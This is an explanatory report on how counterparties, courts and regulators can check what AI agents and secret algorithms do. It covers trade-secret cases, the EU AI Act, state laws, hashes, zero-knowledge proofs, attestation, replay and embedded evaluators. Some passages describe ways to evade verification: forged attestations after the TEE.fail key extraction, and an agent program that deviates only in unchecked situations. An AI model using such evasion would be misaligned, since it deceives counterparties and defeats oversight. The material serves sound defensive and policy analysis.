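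Only seven of the 36 validation studies that prosecutors had cited to show TrueAllele was reliable had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, was an author of six of those. None tested whether the code correctly carried out the published method. In a brief to the court, the campaign group Upturn added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited. Even perfect tests of an older version would not have shown what the newer one did.

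The court's strongest example was FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of cases. After a federal judge allowed outsiders to read its code, they found that it dropped some data from its calculation whenever a certain total exceeded 0.97. FST had passed several validation studies, but its users had not been told that it dropped data, and nothing in its validation documents indicated this.

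The evidence about another rival, STRmix, is less clear. The court reported that reviewers of STRmix's code found errors that had affected 60 cases, but acknowledged elsewhere that testing had first revealed errors in the program. STRmix (2021) responded that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. Code review and testing are best seen as complementary, since the code can reveal a special rule for inputs that testers would not think to try.

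### Wexler's case against a trade secret privilege

But the New Jersey Appellate Division counted 18 US courts that had refused to let outsiders examine TrueAllele's code. Some have relied on a trade secret privilege, which lets the owner of a secret withhold it even when it is relevant evidence.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argued that this privilege should not exist in criminal cases. Her argument has four main parts:

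- Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking unfair advantage of a business. A defendant who wants to test the evidence isn't a competitor.
- Courts already use protective orders in commercial lawsuits, where the person asking for the secret often is a competitor. If these orders are good enough there, they should be good enough when someone's liberty is at stake.
- Companies would claim the privilege too often, because defendants bear the cost of the secrecy.
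- The aim of encouraging innovation doesn't justify withholding the evidence completely. Cofone and Strandburg quote her view that the privilege "overprotects intellectual property" compared with ordinary trade secret law.

Wexler's proposal would not make the code public. Defendants would still have to show that it was relevant, and judges could still restrict who saw it.

### The defence of secrecy

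Perlin argued for secrecy in a statement to the New Jersey court. He said the code would be valuable to at least ten other groups that had developed similar software. It contained about 170,000 lines of dense mathematics, which he said would take a reader about eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. He added that defendants could test the program instead, and that Cybergenetics had published its method.

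Supporters of secrecy can also argue that protective orders sometimes fail and that each new case lets more people read the code. If disclosure drove developers out of the market, innocent people would suffer too, because DNA software can clear suspects. TrueAllele, for example, did not link the other man arrested with Pickett to any of the samples.

These arguments justify limiting who sees the code better than they justify hiding it from everyone. A reviewer doesn't have to read every line to find an important flaw, as the FST case showed. STRmix's makers had to reveal their code in 2015, and six years later the court still described STRmix as TrueAllele's competitor. This suggests that controlled disclosure need not ruin a developer, though one surviving product doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless.

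The innovation argument also depends on who paid for the software. Cofone and Strandburg note that when a government commissions a custom system, the price can cover the cost of development. The developer then doesn't need secrecy to recover its investment. The innovation argument is stronger for a product like TrueAllele, which a company develops before selling it to many customers.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

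In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

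The information the company had given CK didn't fit the decision, because it included a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that CK needed to see her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics and the ranges that received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of other scores produced by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check all this.

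The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The company must give this explanation even if the system is complex, and it must be concise and easy to understand. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how different her data would have had to be to change the result. A complex formula alone or a detailed account of every step would not be enough.

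If a company believes that the required information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. They left the court in Vienna to decide exactly what CK would receive.

Under the ruling, CK can demand an explanation of how her data led to her score, which Loomis did not have for his. But that explanation is written for a person who wants to understand and challenge one decision. A program such as DupocBot would need the formula itself to predict the other agent's next move.

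### The EU's AI Act

These cases all began after a system had produced a result that hurt someone. Newer laws require AI developers to provide information in advance.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to prepare technical documentation, including details such as the model's architecture, training process and computing power used, and to give it to regulators on request. Developers must also provide information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of most open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model.

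In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they aren't sufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, for the evaluation. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving the Commission false information can also lead to such a fine.

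The Act's confidentiality clause allows officials to request only the information they strictly need and requires them to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. The Commission might therefore learn a great deal about an agent that it couldn't share with the agent's counterparties.

The Act also requires detailed documentation for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, but a 2026 amendment postponed this requirement to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

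### State laws in the United States

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish information about their systems, and outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers would help to check it. The report took no position on any particular bill.

California passed SB 53 later that year, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

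Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but the developer makes the first decision about what to remove. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court or regulator makes that decision instead.

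New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar publication requirements and also allows redactions for trade secrets, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Illinois has chosen to add outside audits. Under the proposal that Bommasani and colleagues described while the state was still considering it, developers would publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo an annual third-party audit. An auditor can check claims against internal records that the public never sees, so an audit may make a published protocol more believable. The size of that effect depends on what the auditor can examine and who chooses and pays the auditor.

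### Who receives what

| Recipient | What the law can provide | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of training data in the EU; safety frameworks and model reports in California | Developers may withhold trade secrets |
| A regulator | Technical documentation and, in the EU, access to a model and its source code | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
| An auditor | Internal evidence about whether a developer follows its safety protocol | Covers severe risks, not ordinary dealings |
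| A litigant | The inputs and scores in *Loomis*; the code in *Pickett*; an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Available only in a dispute, often under confidentiality |
| A counterparty | The public documents; in the EU, information for companies that build on a model, and notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system | No general right to read an agent's code |

### Would these laws make program equilibrium possible?

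Program equilibrium depends on code that the counterparty can read in advance, that actually runs, and that stays fixed. None of these laws gives a counterparty all three.

The order in *Pickett* comes closest to giving someone full access to the rule, because it covers the code and the records needed to understand it. But only the defence receives them, years after the program produced its result. The European Commission can inspect a model earlier, but it isn't the counterparty and must keep what it learns confidential. It could in principle act like the mediator in Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues' model, but the AI Act doesn't require it to.

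SB 53 also doesn't require developers to disclose whether their agents keep agreements. The required disclosures concern catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that cheated Alice out of her $100,000 would fall far below this threshold.

Penalties for false statements can make published claims more credible than claims that carry no penalty, but the size of the penalty limits this effect. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a single false statement brought in $5 million of business, the fine alone wouldn't deter it, even if the state were certain to discover the lie.

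Two companies can create stronger duties by contract. Each could promise to show the other its agent's code in confidence, to run only that code and to pay compensation for any breach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1, and its counterparty loses 3. Suppose a court orders the defector's principal to pay 3 whenever the breach is detected, which happens with probability *q*. Defecting then yields 3 − 3*q* on average, compared with 2 for cooperating, so cooperating is at least as good if *q* is 1/3 or more. The contract can therefore deter defection even if most breaches go undetected, but the injured company must be able to prove which program the other side ran.

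## Can an agent prove how it will behave without publishing its code?

Computer scientists have several ways to show which program an agent ran or how it will behave, and some of these methods keep the program secret.

Suppose a buyer's purchasing agent agrees to buy 1,000 valves at $10 each, for delivery in a month. The seller must make the valves before being paid. If the market price falls to $8 before delivery, the buyer could save $2,000 by inventing a defect and buying elsewhere. The seller wants evidence that the agent will pay whenever sound valves arrive on time. The buyer is willing to prove this but won't publish the agent's code, because it also contains the agent's maximum price of $12, which the seller would ask for next time.

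The evidence must cover the program that will handle the delivery, the inputs that program will receive, and any updates the buyer installs before then. No single method below covers all three.

### Publishing a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and for the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The buyer can use this to fix its program in advance:

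1. It adds a long random string to the program file and computes the hash.
2. It sends the hash to the seller before they sign the deal.
3. If a dispute arises, it shows the file to an arbitrator, who computes the hash again and checks that the two match.

Without the random string, a seller who knew the rest of the program could discover the price limit by trying every value from $10.00 upwards until the hash matched.

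A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since the buyer committed to it. The check takes almost no computation, and the seller doesn't have to trust the buyer. But the hash reveals nothing about what the program does, and the buyer might run a different one.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that agents now also acquire new tools while they run, which leaves the hash of their code unchanged. Zhou proposes a certificate that identifies the agent's model and includes a hash of its complete list of tools, so any change to the list invalidates the certificate. Verification takes 97 microseconds in the basic version. A version that lets an agent prove selected facts without revealing the whole list takes 13.8 milliseconds.

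For a closed-source tool, however, the certificate covers only the public description, such as the name, version and interface. The owner could change what the tool does without changing the hash. The certificate also leaves out the agent's memory and its user's instructions, because these change from task to task. The buyer could tell its agent to reject the valves if the market price falls below $9, and the certificate would remain valid, so neither change would be detectable.

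### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove a computation, software turns it into a large system of equations, encoded so that an error in any step spoils much of the system. A few random checks will then almost certainly expose a false result. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the usual procedure for an AI model:

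1. The model's owner publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like the hash with a random string.
2. The owner commits to the input in the same way.
3. The owner runs the model and announces the output.
4. The owner produces a proof that the committed model gives this output for the committed input.
5. Anyone can check the proof against the commitments without seeing the weights or the input.

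The seller doesn't have to trust the buyer, only the cryptography and the proof software. But each proof covers only one run of the program. If the agent pays, the seller can see the money and doesn't need a proof. If the agent rejects the valves, a proof can show that the agreed program made that decision from the inspection data. Before delivery, the seller could describe a situation, such as sound valves arriving after the price has fallen to $8, and ask for proof that the program would pay. That proof wouldn't cover any other situation, and a new version of the program would need new proofs.

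The cost is still high for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a zero-knowledge system called zkLLM with a lighter protocol on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights:

| | zkLLM | Lighter protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's main computation | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

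At zkLLM's speed, an agent that called the model 200 times while handling an order would need more than 21 hours to prove its work, and today's leading models are much larger. Allen and colleagues ask how to make proving orders of magnitude faster so that it can work in real time. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proposes proving the computation layer by layer. Most of these systems also replace a model's ordinary arithmetic with a simplified version, which can change its output. Unless the buyer also uses the simplified model in real dealings, the proof would cover the wrong program.

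The lighter protocol saves time by checking only a sample. The owner commits to all the intermediate values in the network. The checker then traces a random path from an output back to the input, and the owner reveals the values and weights along it. According to Allen and colleagues, protocols of this kind protect strongly against an owner who substitutes a different model, but security against one who fabricates the intermediate values is still an open problem. Each check also reveals some of the weights, which makes the protocol less suitable for a program that must stay secret.

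### *Accountable Algorithms* and the replies

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding automated decision-makers to account. Publishing it isn't sufficient because even experts struggle to predict what code will do, and readers can't tell whether the published code is the code that ran. If the program uses random numbers, as a visa lottery does, running it again may also give a different result.

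Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing the code isn't necessary, because a decision-maker can commit to its rule in advance and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. People can then confirm that it applied the same rule to everyone and didn't invent the rule afterwards. The researchers call this procedural regularity.

Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that technical tools can't prevent discrimination on their own, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. She argued that people must also audit the results. The same objection applies to the valve deal, because a program that rejects every delivery when the market price falls still has procedural regularity if it treats all sellers alike. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman took a middle position in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), arguing that the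 public doesn't always need the code but does need records of how an agency designed, tested and used its algorithm.

Cryptographic tools can prove other properties, but only those that someone has stated precisely. Kroll and colleagues' argument therefore works well for the seller, who knows exactly what the agent must do, but is weaker when nobody knows what might be wrong. For example, people who read the source code of the DNA program FST found that it dropped data, a flaw no one had thought to ask about.

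### Secure hardware and attestation

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can also produce attestation, meaning signed evidence of which program is running:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and vouches for the public key that matches it.
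2. The chip loads the buyer's program into the sealed area and computes its hash.
3. It signs the hash together with a random number from the seller, so that the buyer can't reuse an old signature.
4. The seller checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the agreement.

This fills the largest gap left by a published hash and adds little overhead. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested models with 8 to 70 billion weights on Nvidia's H100 processor and found that the overhead was below 7% for typical queries and close to zero for the largest model.

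The seller must trust the manufacturer and the seal, which is a problem if the buyer owns the machine. In 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between processor and memory. They extracted secret keys from fully updated servers, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. With a signing key, a buyer could sign a false statement about what its agent is running. Using a cloud company's machines would make this harder, but the seller would then have to trust the cloud company.

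The seller also can't learn from attestation what the program with that hash will do. Zhou warns that an agent running on secure hardware can still acquire new tools unnoticed. An update to the program itself is easier to catch because it changes the hash, so the seller can check for one by asking for a fresh attestation just before shipping the valves.

### Replaying recorded decisions

A verifier can also check decisions afterwards. The buyer records the agent's inputs and decisions, and the verifier runs the agreed program on the same inputs to see whether it makes the same decisions.

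Suppose the buyer's real program departs from the agreed one in a share ε of its decisions. It passes *n* randomly chosen checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the verifier rules out any ε that would make this probability less than α, then after *n* clean checks

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*),

which is also the bound that Zhou gives. If α is 5%, 100 clean checks limit ε to about 3%, and 1,000 limit it to about 0.3%. But this applies only to decisions like those the verifier checked. A buyer that plans to cheat only when the price falls below $8 will pass every check until then.

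Language models make replay harder because they don't always give the same answer twice. In 15,120 comparisons across nine models from seven providers, Zhou found that repeatability varied by a factor of 5.8. Even without deliberate randomness, outputs can differ because computers round numbers and different processors may add them in a different order. A verifier must therefore accept small differences, and a dishonest program may pass if its deviations are small enough. Zhou also proves that if one agent in the middle of a chain can't be verified, nothing that depends on it can be either. Replaying the purchasing agent's decisions therefore isn't enough if the buyer relies on another firm's unverifiable agent to inspect the valves.

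Allen and colleagues describe a cheaper system in which nobody reruns a computation unless someone disputes the result. The party that runs the program leaves a deposit, and others have a limited time to object:

1. Both sides commit to a record of every step they computed.
2. The referee compares their records at the halfway point.
3. If these agree, the error lies in the second half. Otherwise, it lies in the first half.
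4. The referee repeats this until only one disputed step remains, then carries out that step and penalises whoever was wrong.

A computation of a billion steps needs about 30 rounds. A cheated seller has good reason to object. If objections always succeed, a deposit slightly above $2,000 removes the buyer's gain from cheating. If they succeed only half the time, the deposit must exceed $4,000. But the seller can't rerun a program it isn't allowed to see, so the two sides would need a verifier that the buyer trusts with the code and the seller trusts to report honestly.

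### Machine-checked certificates

All the checks so far concern particular decisions. If a program is simple enough, a formal proof can cover every decision it could make. The buyer first writes the promise in a formal language. Software called a solver then searches for an input that would break it. If the solver finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the program. If the solver reports that no such input exists, there is nothing to run, so it also produces a certificate, a list of small steps for a simpler program to check. For a toy version of the purchasing agent, the steps might be:

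1. Assume that a delivery meets the contract and the agent doesn't pay.
2. Line 12 marks every delivery that meets the contract as valid.
3. Line 15 pays for every valid delivery.
4. The agent therefore pays, which contradicts the assumption.

Certificates are useful because solvers make mistakes. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and verified checkers accept or reject a solver's answers. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 software packages. The project also found errors in three existing proof checkers, and found five solvers that reported no solution when one existed. For one type of certificate, the verified checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one, so most of the effort goes into writing the program and its proof.

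The seller must still trust the checker, the translation of the program into logic, and the formal statement of the promise. Philipp acknowledges that a wrong statement can receive a valid certificate. For example, if the buyer's statement sets no deadline, a program that pays in a hundred years satisfies it. No outsider yet signs Philipp's records of what users must still trust and matches them to a finished program, so the records don't show what is running.

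A certificate normally comes with the program it describes. But in 2022, Ning Luo and colleagues showed how to prove in zero knowledge that a solver's "no solution" answer is correct, and suggested using this to prove that secret programs are safe. The seller could learn that the program with a given hash always pays for sound valves, without learning about the $12 limit. This is very close to what the buyer wants, but it works only for programs that solvers can handle. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), current proof systems can't formally verify a language model with 13 billion weights.

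### A public guard around a secret program

A purchasing agent that uses a language model is probably too complex for a certificate, but its promise to pay is simple. The buyer can therefore split the agent in two:

1. A secret module negotiates the price and holds the $12 limit.
2. Once the two sides agree, a short public program, the guard, takes control of $10,000.
3. The guard pays the seller when it receives signed messages from the carrier and a testing laboratory confirming that sound valves arrived on time. If they don't arrive by the deadline, it returns the money.
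4. A certificate shows that the guard follows these rules for every possible input, and attestation shows that it is running.
5. The guard accepts no updates until the deal is over.

The negotiating module can then change in any way without affecting the payment. Allen and colleagues similarly argue for protecting the whole system, because safeguards inside a model will be inadequate as agents gain autonomy. A program on a blockchain could also serve as the guard, since many computers run it and no single owner can alter it.

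The guard still depends on truthful messages. As Allen and colleagues explain, a trusted computer can show that data came from a particular source, but not that the data is correct. If the buyer bribes the laboratory, the guard will follow its rules and return the money. The buyer also has to set aside $10,000 for a month, which costs about $50 at an interest rate of 6% a year. The method works only for promises that someone can write down completely, such as "pay on delivery", so it wouldn't work for a promise to "negotiate in good faith".

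### What agents exchange today

Agents that meet online usually exchange much weaker evidence. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file giving its name, provider, web address, skills and login requirements. The provider can sign the card, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it. But the signature doesn't show that a claim such as "this agent honours its price agreements" is true. A well-known company does, however, risk its reputation by signing a false claim.

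ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, adds public records. Xia and colleagues describe its three registries. The identity registry links an agent to a file much like an Agent Card, the reputation registry collects customer feedback, and the validation registry records the results of outside checks. Storing these records on a blockchain makes them hard to alter later but doesn't make them true. According to its text, the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless, and fake accounts could inflate an agent's reputation.

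A validation record could still help the seller if it pointed to an attestation or a proof that the seller could check. The infrastructure for this is immature. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached final status, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

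### Inspection by a trusted third party

The buyer could instead let an inspector read the program in confidence and tell the seller whether it keeps agreements. An inspector can examine things that no current proof covers, including a language model's training and the company's procedures for changing its agent. But the seller must then trust the inspector's skill and independence. If the inspector signs the hash of the version it examined, attestation can later show whether the buyer is running that version.

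An audit's depth matters as much as its independence. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the founding framework of the auditing institute AVERI, defines four levels of assurance for AI audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). When the agent is a language model, much of the auditing consists of tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about behaviour outside the tested settings.

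Cryptography can at least keep the tests secret, so developers can't train a model to pass them. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that evaluators wanted this because they had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, which misses dangers that arise during development and in the company's own use of the model.

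Money and control over publication soon became disputed. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. The article also describes an open letter in which some evaluators objected to such ties, saying that a company's assessors should do no other major business with it.

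According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require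 narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

A separate METR study of Anthropic, published in November, shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which outsiders could hardly have measured. But Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would have helped others speed up too.

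OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced agreements with four organisations. Their work is narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential.
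- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

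ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the project. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme appears much more restrictive than the promised employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

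An embedded evaluator's report would give the valve seller useful background, since it might show that the model behind the purchasing agent doesn't tend to deceive people. Evaluators who stay inside a company can also follow a model through its updates, although OpenAI's first projects are too short for that. But the buyer writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools, and the evaluators at Anthropic can't see customer data, so their evidence covers the model but not the whole agent, which the seller depends on.

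### Who would pay and who would resist

The buyer benefits from being believed, so it has a reason to pay for most of these methods, up to the value of the deals they make possible. The likely exceptions are checks that also serve other people.

| Method | Who would probably pay | Who would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The buyer, at almost no cost | Firms that want to change their agents unnoticed |
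| Zero-knowledge proof | The buyer, for a few valuable decisions | Firms whose agents make many quick, cheap decisions |
| Secure hardware | The buyer, through its cloud bill | Firms that want full control of their own machines |
| Replay | Both sides, or whoever loses a dispute | Firms whose records contain customers' secrets |
| Machine-checked certificate | The buyer, for each new version | Developers who update their programs often |
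| Third-party inspection | The developer, donors or the state | Developers that fear leaks or bad findings |

Inspection has the hardest funding problem, because its findings help many people who have no contract with the developer. An inspector that depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids fees by relying on donations, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it free access to their models. The companies decide whether to grant that access, so even an inspector that takes no fees risks losing it by displeasing them.
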